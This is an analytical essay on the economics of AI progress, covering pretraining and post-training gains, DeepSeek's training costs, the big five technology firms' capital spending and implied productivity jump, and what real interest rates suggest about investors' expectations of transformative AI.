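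The higher figure is probably due to a difference in what the methods count. Estimates based on loss cover only pretraining, while test scores also rise with post-training, when developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models such as o3 appeared. At that rate, the 22-point gap between the two models is about a year and a half of progress that pretraining loss would not show.

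Post-training can also improve a model more than a bigger budget for the base model does. According to an analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 nonetheless scores higher.

A deeper problem is that the sum treats money and algorithms as independent, when many algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and the LSTM, the design it replaced. With about 10^15 operations, the Transformer matched an LSTM that used six times as much compute. At 10^17 operations the advantage was 28 times, and extrapolating to the scale of the first Transformers in 2017 gives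 91 times.

The researchers who ran those experiments estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute kept growing. The gain would have been 155-fold for a developer limited to 10^18 operations throughout. Efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first case and every thirteen in the second, so roughly half of the progress, on a log scale, depended on having more compute.

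If that proportion also held for the sixfold estimate, half of the algorithms' 53 percent would have depended on more compute. Spending supplied about four fifths of the growth in compute and hardware supplied the rest, so about 21 points of the algorithms' share would have depended on spending. Adding spending's direct contribution of 37 percent would bring the total to 58 percent of the growth. That total leaves out the effect of money spent on the experiments and researchers that discover better algorithms. Forethought cautions that the evidence concerns pretraining and that no comparable measurements exist for reinforcement learning.

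### The evidence of late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which outsiders had never seen. Pachocki released it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), partly to support common safety limits based on this measure. The losses were measured on code from OpenAI's own systems, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, so they can't be compared with the floor of 1.7 above. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent.

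METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits one straight line to the models before that month and another to those after it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

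Part of the break may be due to OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and a good deal of unused compute all at once. The numbers are consistent with this explanation. The decline averaged roughly 0.04 a year over the about three and a half years between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, which is twice the slope of METR's first line but less than a third of the slope of the second.

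Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4.

Mowshowitz observes that the loss curve is nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. OpenAI's compute budget was growing quickly at the time, so a forecast based on it would have been badly wrong about pretraining loss but right that models would become more capable. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms.

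In his account of Anthropic, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that some of the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26, at least five times as much. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so the fivefold yearly trend, which is built largely on outside estimates, may overstate recent growth. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's budget is consistent with that, since its compute spending has grown fourfold a year even though its final runs have stayed fairly small.

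### DeepSeek and the cost of catching up

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the base model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that frontier AI could be built for less than American companies were spending, and the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17 percent in a day.

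The price was low but not far from what the trends implied. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4 times, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, so the cost should have fallen by a factor of about 12 in that time. A run that cost $60 million in GPT-4's generation should have cost about $5 million by then, and even less at the sixfold rate for algorithms.

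DeepSeek's figure also covered only the final run, at an assumed rental price for the chips. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Those omitted costs can be large. Among roughly similar Chinese developers, Z.ai spent $183 million on research and training compute in the first half of 2025, about 33 times the price of V3's final run, and Minimax spent $142 million in nine months.

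DeepSeek's release is therefore weak evidence that developing frontier models doesn't require large amounts of capital. A cheap model would likely appear some time after an expensive one whether or not the expensive one had to come first. Companies with large budgets can also use efficient methods, and can apply them to more chips.

A model by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that spending does not buy a lasting lead. It compares a rich developer, whose investment grows by a factor of 3.57 each year, with a poor one whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The rich developer pulls ahead at first, but because returns to compute diminish, the difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks as both approach the lowest achievable loss. With the 2020 exponent, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that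 the model has limits. It assumes that all developers train their systems to predict the same fixed body of human text, whereas reinforcement learning may teach skills that the text does not contain. Their data on real models are also mixed. Models with a fixed price per use have caught up quickly, but models of a fixed size may be falling further behind.

Investors have more reason than users to care about this. If rivals can copy each advance cheaply within a year or two, a developer must recover its research costs in that time or keep spending to stay ahead.

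### What a funding collapse would do

If money causes progress, taking it away should slow progress. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a post from spring 2025, argues that a recession or falling share prices would make investors demand profits, so developers would move people and chips from research to products such as customer-service agents. Work on an AI that can do AI research would be cut early, because it earns little until it succeeds.

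The accounts show how much developers have depended on investors. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 exceeded its revenue by $5.2 billion. It spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute, so it would have lost money even without that spending. Minimax's revenue covered 17 percent of its expenses, and Z.ai's covered 9 percent.

In the starting example, if spending on training stopped growing but did not fall, effective compute would grow 1.4 × 6 = 8.4 times a year instead of 29. On a log scale, that is 63 percent of the former pace. If the half of algorithmic progress that relied on growing compute also disappeared, the pace would fall to about 36 percent. A collapse in spending would do more damage, because developers would lay off researchers and run fewer experiments, and chip makers would have less money for new designs. Progress would slow sharply but would be unlikely to stop.

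The chips already bought would also keep working if their owners went bankrupt. A buyer could rent them out at a lower price, which would make research cheaper for whoever was left, but only for the few years the chips last.

Replies to the post also object that if start-ups ran out of money, frontier research could continue inside companies like Google, which reached the front of the field while earning large profits from other businesses. Governments that feared losing to a rival might support it too. A collapse in venture funding would then change who does the research more than whether it happens. A fall in the technology giants' profits would be more serious, since those companies also build most of the data centres.

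The post predicted that developers would turn towards profit within 12 to 18 months. Towards the end of that period, Anthropic's compute spending reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. The timing was wrong, but the mechanism remains untested because investors have not yet withdrawn.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

Progress could also slow without any panic, because inputs can't keep growing at the present rate for long. Anthropic's compute spending was close to $40 billion a year in late 2026. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would reach about $10 trillion a year in 2030, roughly a third of current American GDP. Some forecasters conclude that progress will slow markedly unless AI becomes able to speed up its own development by around 2030.

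Spending on single training runs has more room to grow. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2027 and costs rose 2.4 times a year, the largest run in 2030 would cost about $14 billion, which several technology companies could afford. But chips may run short before money does. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, while training compute grows by a factor of 5. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of the world's new chips would double every year. If that share were 1 percent in 2026, it would be 16 percent in 2030 and 64 percent in 2032.

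Developers have also gained compute by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029. Developers would then need even more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

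Progress could continue past 2030 despite these limits. Hardware and algorithms would keep improving, and if AI revenue grew fast enough, it could pay for larger budgets than seem possible now. Capability growth could also slow less than spending growth, because much of the past gain came from algorithms. But some of those algorithmic gains depend on scale and would shrink if compute grew slowly, so past rates of algorithmic progress are an optimistic guide to such a period.

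AI might make up the difference by doing more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labor or compute only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the effect has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. These figures, which they describe as rough, suggest that developers in 2026 still needed growing budgets to keep progress accelerating.

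## Capital spending by five US technology firms, and the productivity gain it implies

A few companies much larger than the frontier developers pay for most of the chips and buildings. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) attribute the vast majority of AI infrastructure spending to Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and calculate how much AI must raise productivity for that spending to break even.

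### The five budgets

The figures below are in billions of dollars. The October guidance comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except for Oracle's figure, which covers the year to May 2027 and comes from *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026). The other figures come from Wachter and Wachter, who use the spring forecast for 2026 in their calculation.

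| Firm | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, spring forecast | 2026, October guidance | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | about 70 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 800 | 1,090 |
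| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

The total was flat between 2022 and 2023, then grew about fivefold in three years. Wachter and Wachter estimate that spending in the late-1990s telecommunications boom peaked at about 1.5 percent of US GDP, a share the five firms passed in 2026. The firms' shares are approximate because they compare worldwide spending with US GDP.

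Wachter and Wachter based their estimate for 2027 on signed contracts, leases that had yet to start and revenue targets, because no firm had published a budget for that year. The estimate may prove about right. In October, Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest firms alone are likely to spend $1 trillion that year.

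The budgets also leave the firms with less spare cash. Free cash flow, which is the cash from a firm's operations minus its capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 for the four firms other than Oracle. In the last quarter of that period it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. It is therefore harder to argue in 2026 than it was in 2024 that these firms are investing money they have no better use for, so the 2026 budgets are somewhat better evidence that they sincerely believe in AI.

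Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's figure includes spending on warehouses, for instance, and its cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026.

### Differences in accounting

The firms define capital spending differently. Microsoft includes finance leases, which are close enough to purchases that the tenant records the building as its own asset, but excludes operating leases, which are ordinary rent. In July 2026 it raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. A lease of a given length then covers a smaller part of the building's life, so more leases count as rent. Microsoft's forecast for its 2026 capital spending fell from roughly $190 billion to $175 billion, although Microsoft (2026) told investors that its plans were otherwise unchanged. In October it cut the forecast by another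 $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

Microsoft's earlier figures in the table cover less of its spending than the later ones. Wachter and Wachter took them from a line in the company's cash-flow statement that they say already includes finance leases, but Microsoft's own account suggests it does not. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment and added $5.6 billion of finance leases, which together make up its reported $41 billion of capital expenditure. For the quarter to September 2025, the cash figure was $19.4 billion, while Directions on Microsoft (2025) gives capital expenditure of $34.9 billion. The table therefore overstates Microsoft's growth between 2025 and 2026.

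A smaller error has the opposite effect. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their 2025 columns stop in mid-2025, while their 2026 columns start around the end of that year. The roughly $70 billion they spent in between appears in neither column.

Oracle's customers pay for part of its equipment. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports capital expenditure of $28.5 billion for June to August 2026, or $18.0 billion after subtracting customers' prepayments. Other customers buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. Oracle puts the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion. Stan reports that Oracle's gross spending for the year to May 2027 will be $20 billion to $25 billion above the $70 billion in the table. The net figure is the better guide to Oracle's own beliefs, since customers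 paid the rest.

### Apple stayed out

Apple is rich enough to build on the same scale, but it is not among the five. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 510 large American companies from 1 to 5 on their use of AI, based on their annual reports. Since 2023, every member of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of leading technology companies, has scored 5 except Apple. The paper also finds that fewer than six technology firms have very large capital budgets.

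The difference between Apple's capital spending and that of the other firms may reflect their businesses rather than their managers' beliefs about AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing, so they can rent out their data centres. Apple mainly sells devices and can pay other companies for the models it needs. Across their whole sample, Yu and colleagues find no significant link between using AI and capital expenditure, as one would expect if most users rent. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so ordinary cloud rentals explain its budget less well than those of the other four.

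### From spending to a productivity jump

Wachter and Wachter split the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output *Y* depends on its capital *K* and its productivity *z*:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

A firm keeps buying capital until the last dollar of it earns only as much as it costs. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of 15 percent a year and that AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year, so the last dollar must earn 40 cents a year. If productivity rises, more capital can earn that much. In this model, the capital a firm wants is proportional to productivity, *z*, so if productivity jumps by a factor *J*, the firm wants *J* times as much capital.

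Wachter and Wachter next estimate how much capital the firms had at the start. Because spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, they assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced capital that wore out or became obsolete. If a quarter of the capital needs replacing each year, the firms started with $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion.

They then suppose that the jump happened just before 2024. Over the following four years the firms replace a year's losses on the old stock (*dK*, where *d* is yearly depreciation), expand to the new level ((*J* − 1)*K*), and replace three years' losses on the larger stock (3*dJK*). Total investment *I* is the sum:

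I = dK + (J − 1)K + 3dJK

Solving for the jump gives

J = (I/K + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d)

Investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion, so

J = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

If the firms had gone on spending $155 billion a year, *I* would have been 620 and *J* exactly 1, meaning no jump.

The firms want about $1,670 billion of AI capital, up from $620 billion. Each extra dollar must earn 40 cents a year after wages, electricity and other running costs, so the extra $1,050 billion must earn about $420 billion a year. This is the break-even figure for a 15 percent return, so firms that expect a higher return must expect a larger jump. The jump applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3 percent of output before the boom. Firms that expect a 2.7-fold jump therefore expect a much larger computing industry, which is far short of expecting transformative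 AI.

### Testing the estimate

The inputs are uncertain, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Implied jump |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Spending in 2027 stays at the 2026 level of $755 billion | 2.4 |
| Equipment lasts six years instead of four, so K = $930 billion | 2.3 |
| Both of these changes | 2.1 |
| Equipment loses 15 percent a year, so K = $1,033 billion | 2.2 |
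| A tenth of the spending only reflects higher prices | 2.5 |
| Half of the 2022 spending was not for AI and never grew | 4.4 |

The estimate for 2027 makes up 44 percent of *I*, but removing all growth in that year lowers the result only to 2.4. Assuming a longer asset life also lowers the result, because the same spending in 2022 would have maintained a larger stock, making the later spending a smaller multiple of that stock. Alphabet uses a six-year life for its servers in its accounts. Wachter and Wachter prefer four years, and note that Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because of the pace of development in AI, according to the company.

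They ran the 15 percent test themselves, for a data centre whose buildings last 20 years and whose equipment lasts five. They reject its result of 2.2 because, they argue, the jump is a real event and shouldn't change with an accounting convention. This defence is weak, because they used a depreciation rate to estimate the jump in the first place.

If half of the 2022 budget went on warehouses and offices, as in the last line of the table, the AI sector started out half as large and must have grown by a larger factor. The extra capital is still $1,050 billion and must still earn about $420 billion a year, so the dollar figures are more reliable than the factor of 2.7.

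The first of two more serious problems is that Wachter and Wachter don't allow for ordinary growth in spending. Suppose AI had not taken off and the five budgets had grown by 15 percent a year from 2022 because businesses kept moving their computing to the cloud. The firms would have spent about $1,020 billion from 2024 to 2027, and the formula would still give a jump of 1.4.

The second is that the firms may be buying on a chance. In the same model, if there is a probability *p* of a jump by a factor *J* next year, a firm multiplies the capital it wants by

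[1 + p(J^(2/3) − 1)]^(3/2)

This is about 2.7 with either a 50 percent chance of a fivefold jump or a 25 percent chance of a tenfold jump. Wachter and Wachter get a single answer by assuming that before 2028 nobody anticipates further jumps. They call this assumption "admittedly unrealistic" and accept that anticipation would make the first jump smaller.

### The firms one by one

Wachter and Wachter also apply the formula to each company. The last column below, calculated from their inputs, shows how much more capital each firm wants than it had in 2022.

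| Firm | Investment 2024–2027 | Implied jump | Extra capital wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $700 billion | 2.0 | $250 billion |
| Meta | $441 billion | 2.5 | $180 billion |
| Alphabet | $579 billion | 3.1 | $260 billion |
| Microsoft | $534 billion | 3.6 | $250 billion |
| Oracle | $198 billion | 6.1 | $100 billion |

Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022, so any serious entry into AI would produce a large multiple like its 6.1. Amazon's multiple is smaller partly because its starting figure includes its warehouses. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Oracle's managers have three times as much faith in AI as Amazon's. In dollars, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are investing almost the same amount.

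Microsoft's share of that investment must earn about $100 billion a year. In early 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, its AI business had annualized revenue of $37 billion, up 123 percent from a year earlier. At that growth rate, revenue would reach about $83 billion after one more year and about $184 billion after two, before subtracting running costs. The investment could plausibly earn enough, but only if growth of this kind continues for a while after the money is spent.

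### Three scenarios to 2030

A single jump would add about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter get larger effects by assuming a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Wachter and Wachter's name | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
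| None | Moderate | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | Transformative | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | Singularity | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

(Their introduction gives about 40 percent for the last case, but the abstract and the detailed results give 58.)

Only the top row comes from the firms' spending. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it is the point of greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they cite forecasters' wide disagreement in support. The average gain across the three scenarios is about 26 percent of GDP, and most of it comes from the 50 percent assumption. The 20 and 58 percent figures are inputs, so they don't show what the market believes. Wachter and Wachter estimate the probability of jumps after 2030 from share prices, and they find that the boom would push up interest rates slightly.

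The top row implies that if the jump in productivity is real but no others follow, the five firms will soon have all the capital they want and need only replace what wears out. Their investment would then settle at $441 billion a year, about 60 percent below the estimate for 2027. Chip makers and construction companies would face a slump even though the firms had judged the technology correctly.

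Even 5 percent is far above what some economists expect. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He based it on which tasks AI can do, how much it saves on each, and how much of the economy those tasks make up. The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, since GDP can grow because firms install more capital, even if the productivity Acemoglu estimated does not rise. But this difference explains only part of the gap.

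The task-based method could miss products and uses that do not exist yet. The investment-based method shows only what firms must believe, and they may be wrong. Evidence from users so far gives little support for that belief. Yu and colleagues find that by 2025, 11 percent of S&P 500 companies had built AI deeply into their business, and that these companies had higher profit margins but no more revenue per employee than others. Their data predate the much more capable models of 2026.

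### Over-optimism and races

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method identifies the productivity jump that managers believe in, and that managers can all be wrong together, as the fibre builders were. They write that if this happens, it will be the largest misallocation of capital in history. They reply that some managers invest too little because they are averse to risk, attached to the way things are or fond of a quiet life. That is true of managers in general, but it doesn't seem to describe these five companies.

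Wachter and Wachter also argue that their numbers are modest compared with what some executives predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" arriving by about 2028. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in all. The AI sector in their model produces $2.34 trillion after the first jump. It would have to grow 22-fold to reach $52 trillion, which would take about three more jumps, one more than in their most extreme scenario. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years.

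These statements are poor evidence that the estimate is conservative. Amodei and Musk risk little by making them, raise money on the strength of such forecasts, and do not run any of the five companies. The comparison is more useful for showing that someone could justify the five firms' budgets without believing Amodei's and Musk's predictions.

A harder objection is that the firms may be in a race. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes most of the reward. Each competitor invests as if it may win, so together they invest more than they would if they cooperated. Suppose five firms agree that the market will need $1 trillion of data centres, and each expects to serve 40 percent of it. Each builds $400 billion worth, for a total of $2 trillion. An observer who took that total as the firms' estimate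 of the market would get twice their actual estimate.

Wachter and Wachter reply that each firm's own spending implies a jump of at least 2.0, even if the firm acts as though it will be the sole survivor. But the formula can give the same result for a firm that expects AI to be more productive and one that expects to take its rivals' customers, because both want more capital. If Amazon expected to take over the other four firms' 2022 business, with no improvement in technology, it would want 2.4 times its capital. Alphabet and Meta would want 5 times theirs, Microsoft more than 6 and Oracle 31. Each multiple is larger than the jump Wachter and Wachter calculate for that company.

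Rivalry can't be the whole explanation. The five firms compete in only some of their markets; Oracle, for example, doesn't compete with Amazon in retail. If they were only fighting over a fixed number of customers, some of them should also have empty data centres by now, but Microsoft and Oracle both report more demand than they can serve. Competition for market share probably accounts for part of the 2.7, but the budgets alone don't show how much.

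Market power would instead make the estimate too low. A firm that wanted to keep prices high would build less than the technology justified, so its spending would imply a smaller productivity gain than it expected.

### Ordinary reasons to build

A cloud company whose customers are waiting for capacity has a reason to build, whatever it believes about AI's future. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October 2025, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." Nine months later Microsoft reported that revenue from Azure, its cloud platform, had passed $100 billion a year and that demand still exceeded supply. Nearly 90 percent of its cloud revenue came from customers that don't build frontier models. Oracle (2026) also says that demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply, and reports signed contracts worth $664 billion.

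AI developers account for a larger share of signed contracts than of current sales. Microsoft's order book grew by 84 percent in the year to June 2026, but by 25 percent excluding OpenAI. The data centres planned for 2028 therefore depend more than today's on a few customers that are themselves betting on AI.

Firms also build to protect their existing profits, as railway companies did when they built branch lines in the 1840s. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary computing, storage and networking. A customer who moved its AI work to a rival might therefore move the rest of its business too. Suppose that a data centre costs $10 billion a year and earns $8 billion. It loses $2 billion a year on its own, but it is still worth building if the firm would otherwise lose $3 billion a year of existing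 profit. Wachter and Wachter's method would treat this spending as evidence that the firm expects higher productivity, even though the firm expects the data centre itself to lose money.

Much of the equipment can serve other purposes, and firms can stop buying it at short notice. Hood told investors in July that if demand changes, "you just slow down" the purchases of processors, which are the largest part of the cost and arrive fairly quickly after an order. Short-lived equipment of this kind made up about two thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter to June 2026, and *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) puts the share for July to September at about three quarters. Some of this equipment is general-purpose processors, which run ordinary software as well as AI.

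A firm that can adjust its plans every few months is not risking much on a forecast of AI in 2030, and its managers may even expect setbacks. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the same call that everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, the year a railway boom in America ended in a financial crash. He expected ups and downs but thought the long-term shift was clear.

Several executives have said they would rather build too much than too little. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and that Google could find other uses for the infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher. Jassy told investors in October 2026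 that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity would not last that long.

Such remarks compare the sizes of two losses but not their likelihoods. Suppose a firm builds a $100 billion data centre and would lose $60 billion if AI demand never came, because it could recover only $40 billion. If the demand did come, the firm would make $150 billion on top of its costs, including the business it kept from going to rivals. It should then build if it thinks the chance of success is above 60/(60 + 150), or 29 percent. Its managers could think that the AI boom will probably disappoint and still approve the project. If the people who made the remarks about underinvesting meant them, their firms' budgets are weaker evidence of confidence than they look, because the larger the loss from underinvesting relative to overinvesting, the less confidence a firm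 needs to spend.

### A forecast from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could match human researchers by about 2027. In one essay he forecast that annual worldwide investment in AI would reach roughly $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. At the time, the five firms were on course for $226 billion of capital spending in 2024, including spending unrelated to AI.

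The 2026 figure turned out to be too low. The five firms' guidance comes to about $800 billion, and subtracting all of their 2022 spending as unrelated to AI still leaves about $645 billion. These figures exclude Musk's xAI, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and everything built by Chinese firms. A forecast that assumed rapid growth of 20 percent a year from the 2023 total would have given $260 billion for 2026.

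To reach the $2 trillion forecast for 2028, spending would have to grow by 58 percent a year from $800 billion in 2026. If Wachter and Wachter are right about 2027, the five firms' spending would have to grow by 83 percent in 2028, unless other investors supplied much of the total.

Aschenbrenner's success is some evidence for his argument that AI revenue would grow and that large companies would pay for ever larger data centres. It is much weaker evidence for his predictions about the technology. Firms that had customers waiting, feared their rivals and could reuse the equipment might have spent $800 billion in 2026 whether or not AI was about to match human researchers.

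## What bond and share prices say about expected AI growth

Millions of investors set the prices of bonds and shares, and most of them, unlike the managers of the five companies, don't have to justify building data centres. The most useful price for judging investors' expectations is the real interest rate, the rate a loan pays above inflation. The US government sells bonds called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so the yield on a ten-year TIPS is close to a direct measure of the ten-year real rate.

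### Why growth and extinction should both raise real rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates would rise steeply if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer or dead in ten years, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

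Suppose a person gives up a little consumption this year, lends it at the real rate *r*, and consumes the proceeds next year. Let *u′(C)* be the value of a little extra consumption to someone who already consumes *C*, *ρ* the person's impatience, and *δ* the chance of extinction during the year. The person is saving the right amount when the value given up equals the value expected in return:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) × u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

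Economists usually assume that u′(C) = C^(−1/σ), where σ measures people's willingness to shift consumption from one year to another. If consumption grows at the rate *g*, taking logarithms gives, for small rates,

r ≈ ρ + g/σ + δ

With log utility, σ is 1, and each percentage point of expected growth adds one point to the real rate. If impatience is 1 percent, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 1 percent adds about one more point.

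This example assumes that investors are sure how fast the economy will grow. Suppose instead that they see a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth throughout the next decade, and otherwise expect 2 percent. Average expected growth is 4.8 percent, but the ten-year rate rises by only about one point. The rise is small because bond prices depend on the average value of extra consumption, and that value is unchanged in nine cases out of ten. A 50 percent chance of 30 percent growth would raise the rate by more than six points. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but weak evidence that they consider it impossible.

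### What current yields imply

The ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure four days later. If investors have log utility and discount the future by 1 percent a year out of impatience, growth and extinction risk together make up the remaining two points or so, which ordinary growth can account for.

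Halperin drew a similar conclusion in March from a 30-year real rate of 2.75 percent. In an interview with the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he called the rate the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks it shows that markets don't expect 30 percent growth any time soon. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5 percent growth instead of the usual 2 or 3.

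The ten-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and has since risen by about 1.3 points. If AI were the only cause, the same calculation as above would give roughly a 13 percent chance of explosive growth over the decade. But there are many other causes. A September auction of ten-year TIPS produced the highest yield since 2008, and 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026) points to tariffs, the conflict between the United States and Iran, and rapid borrowing by governments and companies. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February was in real rates, so expected inflation explains little of it.

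Forces like these can move rates a long way. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, attributes a fall of about five percentage points over half a century to changes in the supply of and demand for capital, so 1.3 points could easily have nothing to do with AI. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, adds that, judging by the 1990s, real rates would be higher if a long productivity boom were coming. In that earlier boom, output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year for about eight years, up from 1.7 percent.

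### Evidence from other countries

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries and forecasters' ten-year predictions for 89 countries. After adjusting for the risk of government default, they found that real rates rose by about half a point on average when forecasters raised their growth predictions by one point. The relationship was positive in every version of the test. By that estimate, expecting 10 percent growth instead of 2 would raise real rates by about four points, not eight, which would still be a very large increase.

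However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in real rates, so an observer can't infer a change in expected growth from a small movement in rates. The main tests also excluded cases in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Including them didn't change the direction of the results, but applying the results to a jump of eight points still means extrapolating far beyond the data.

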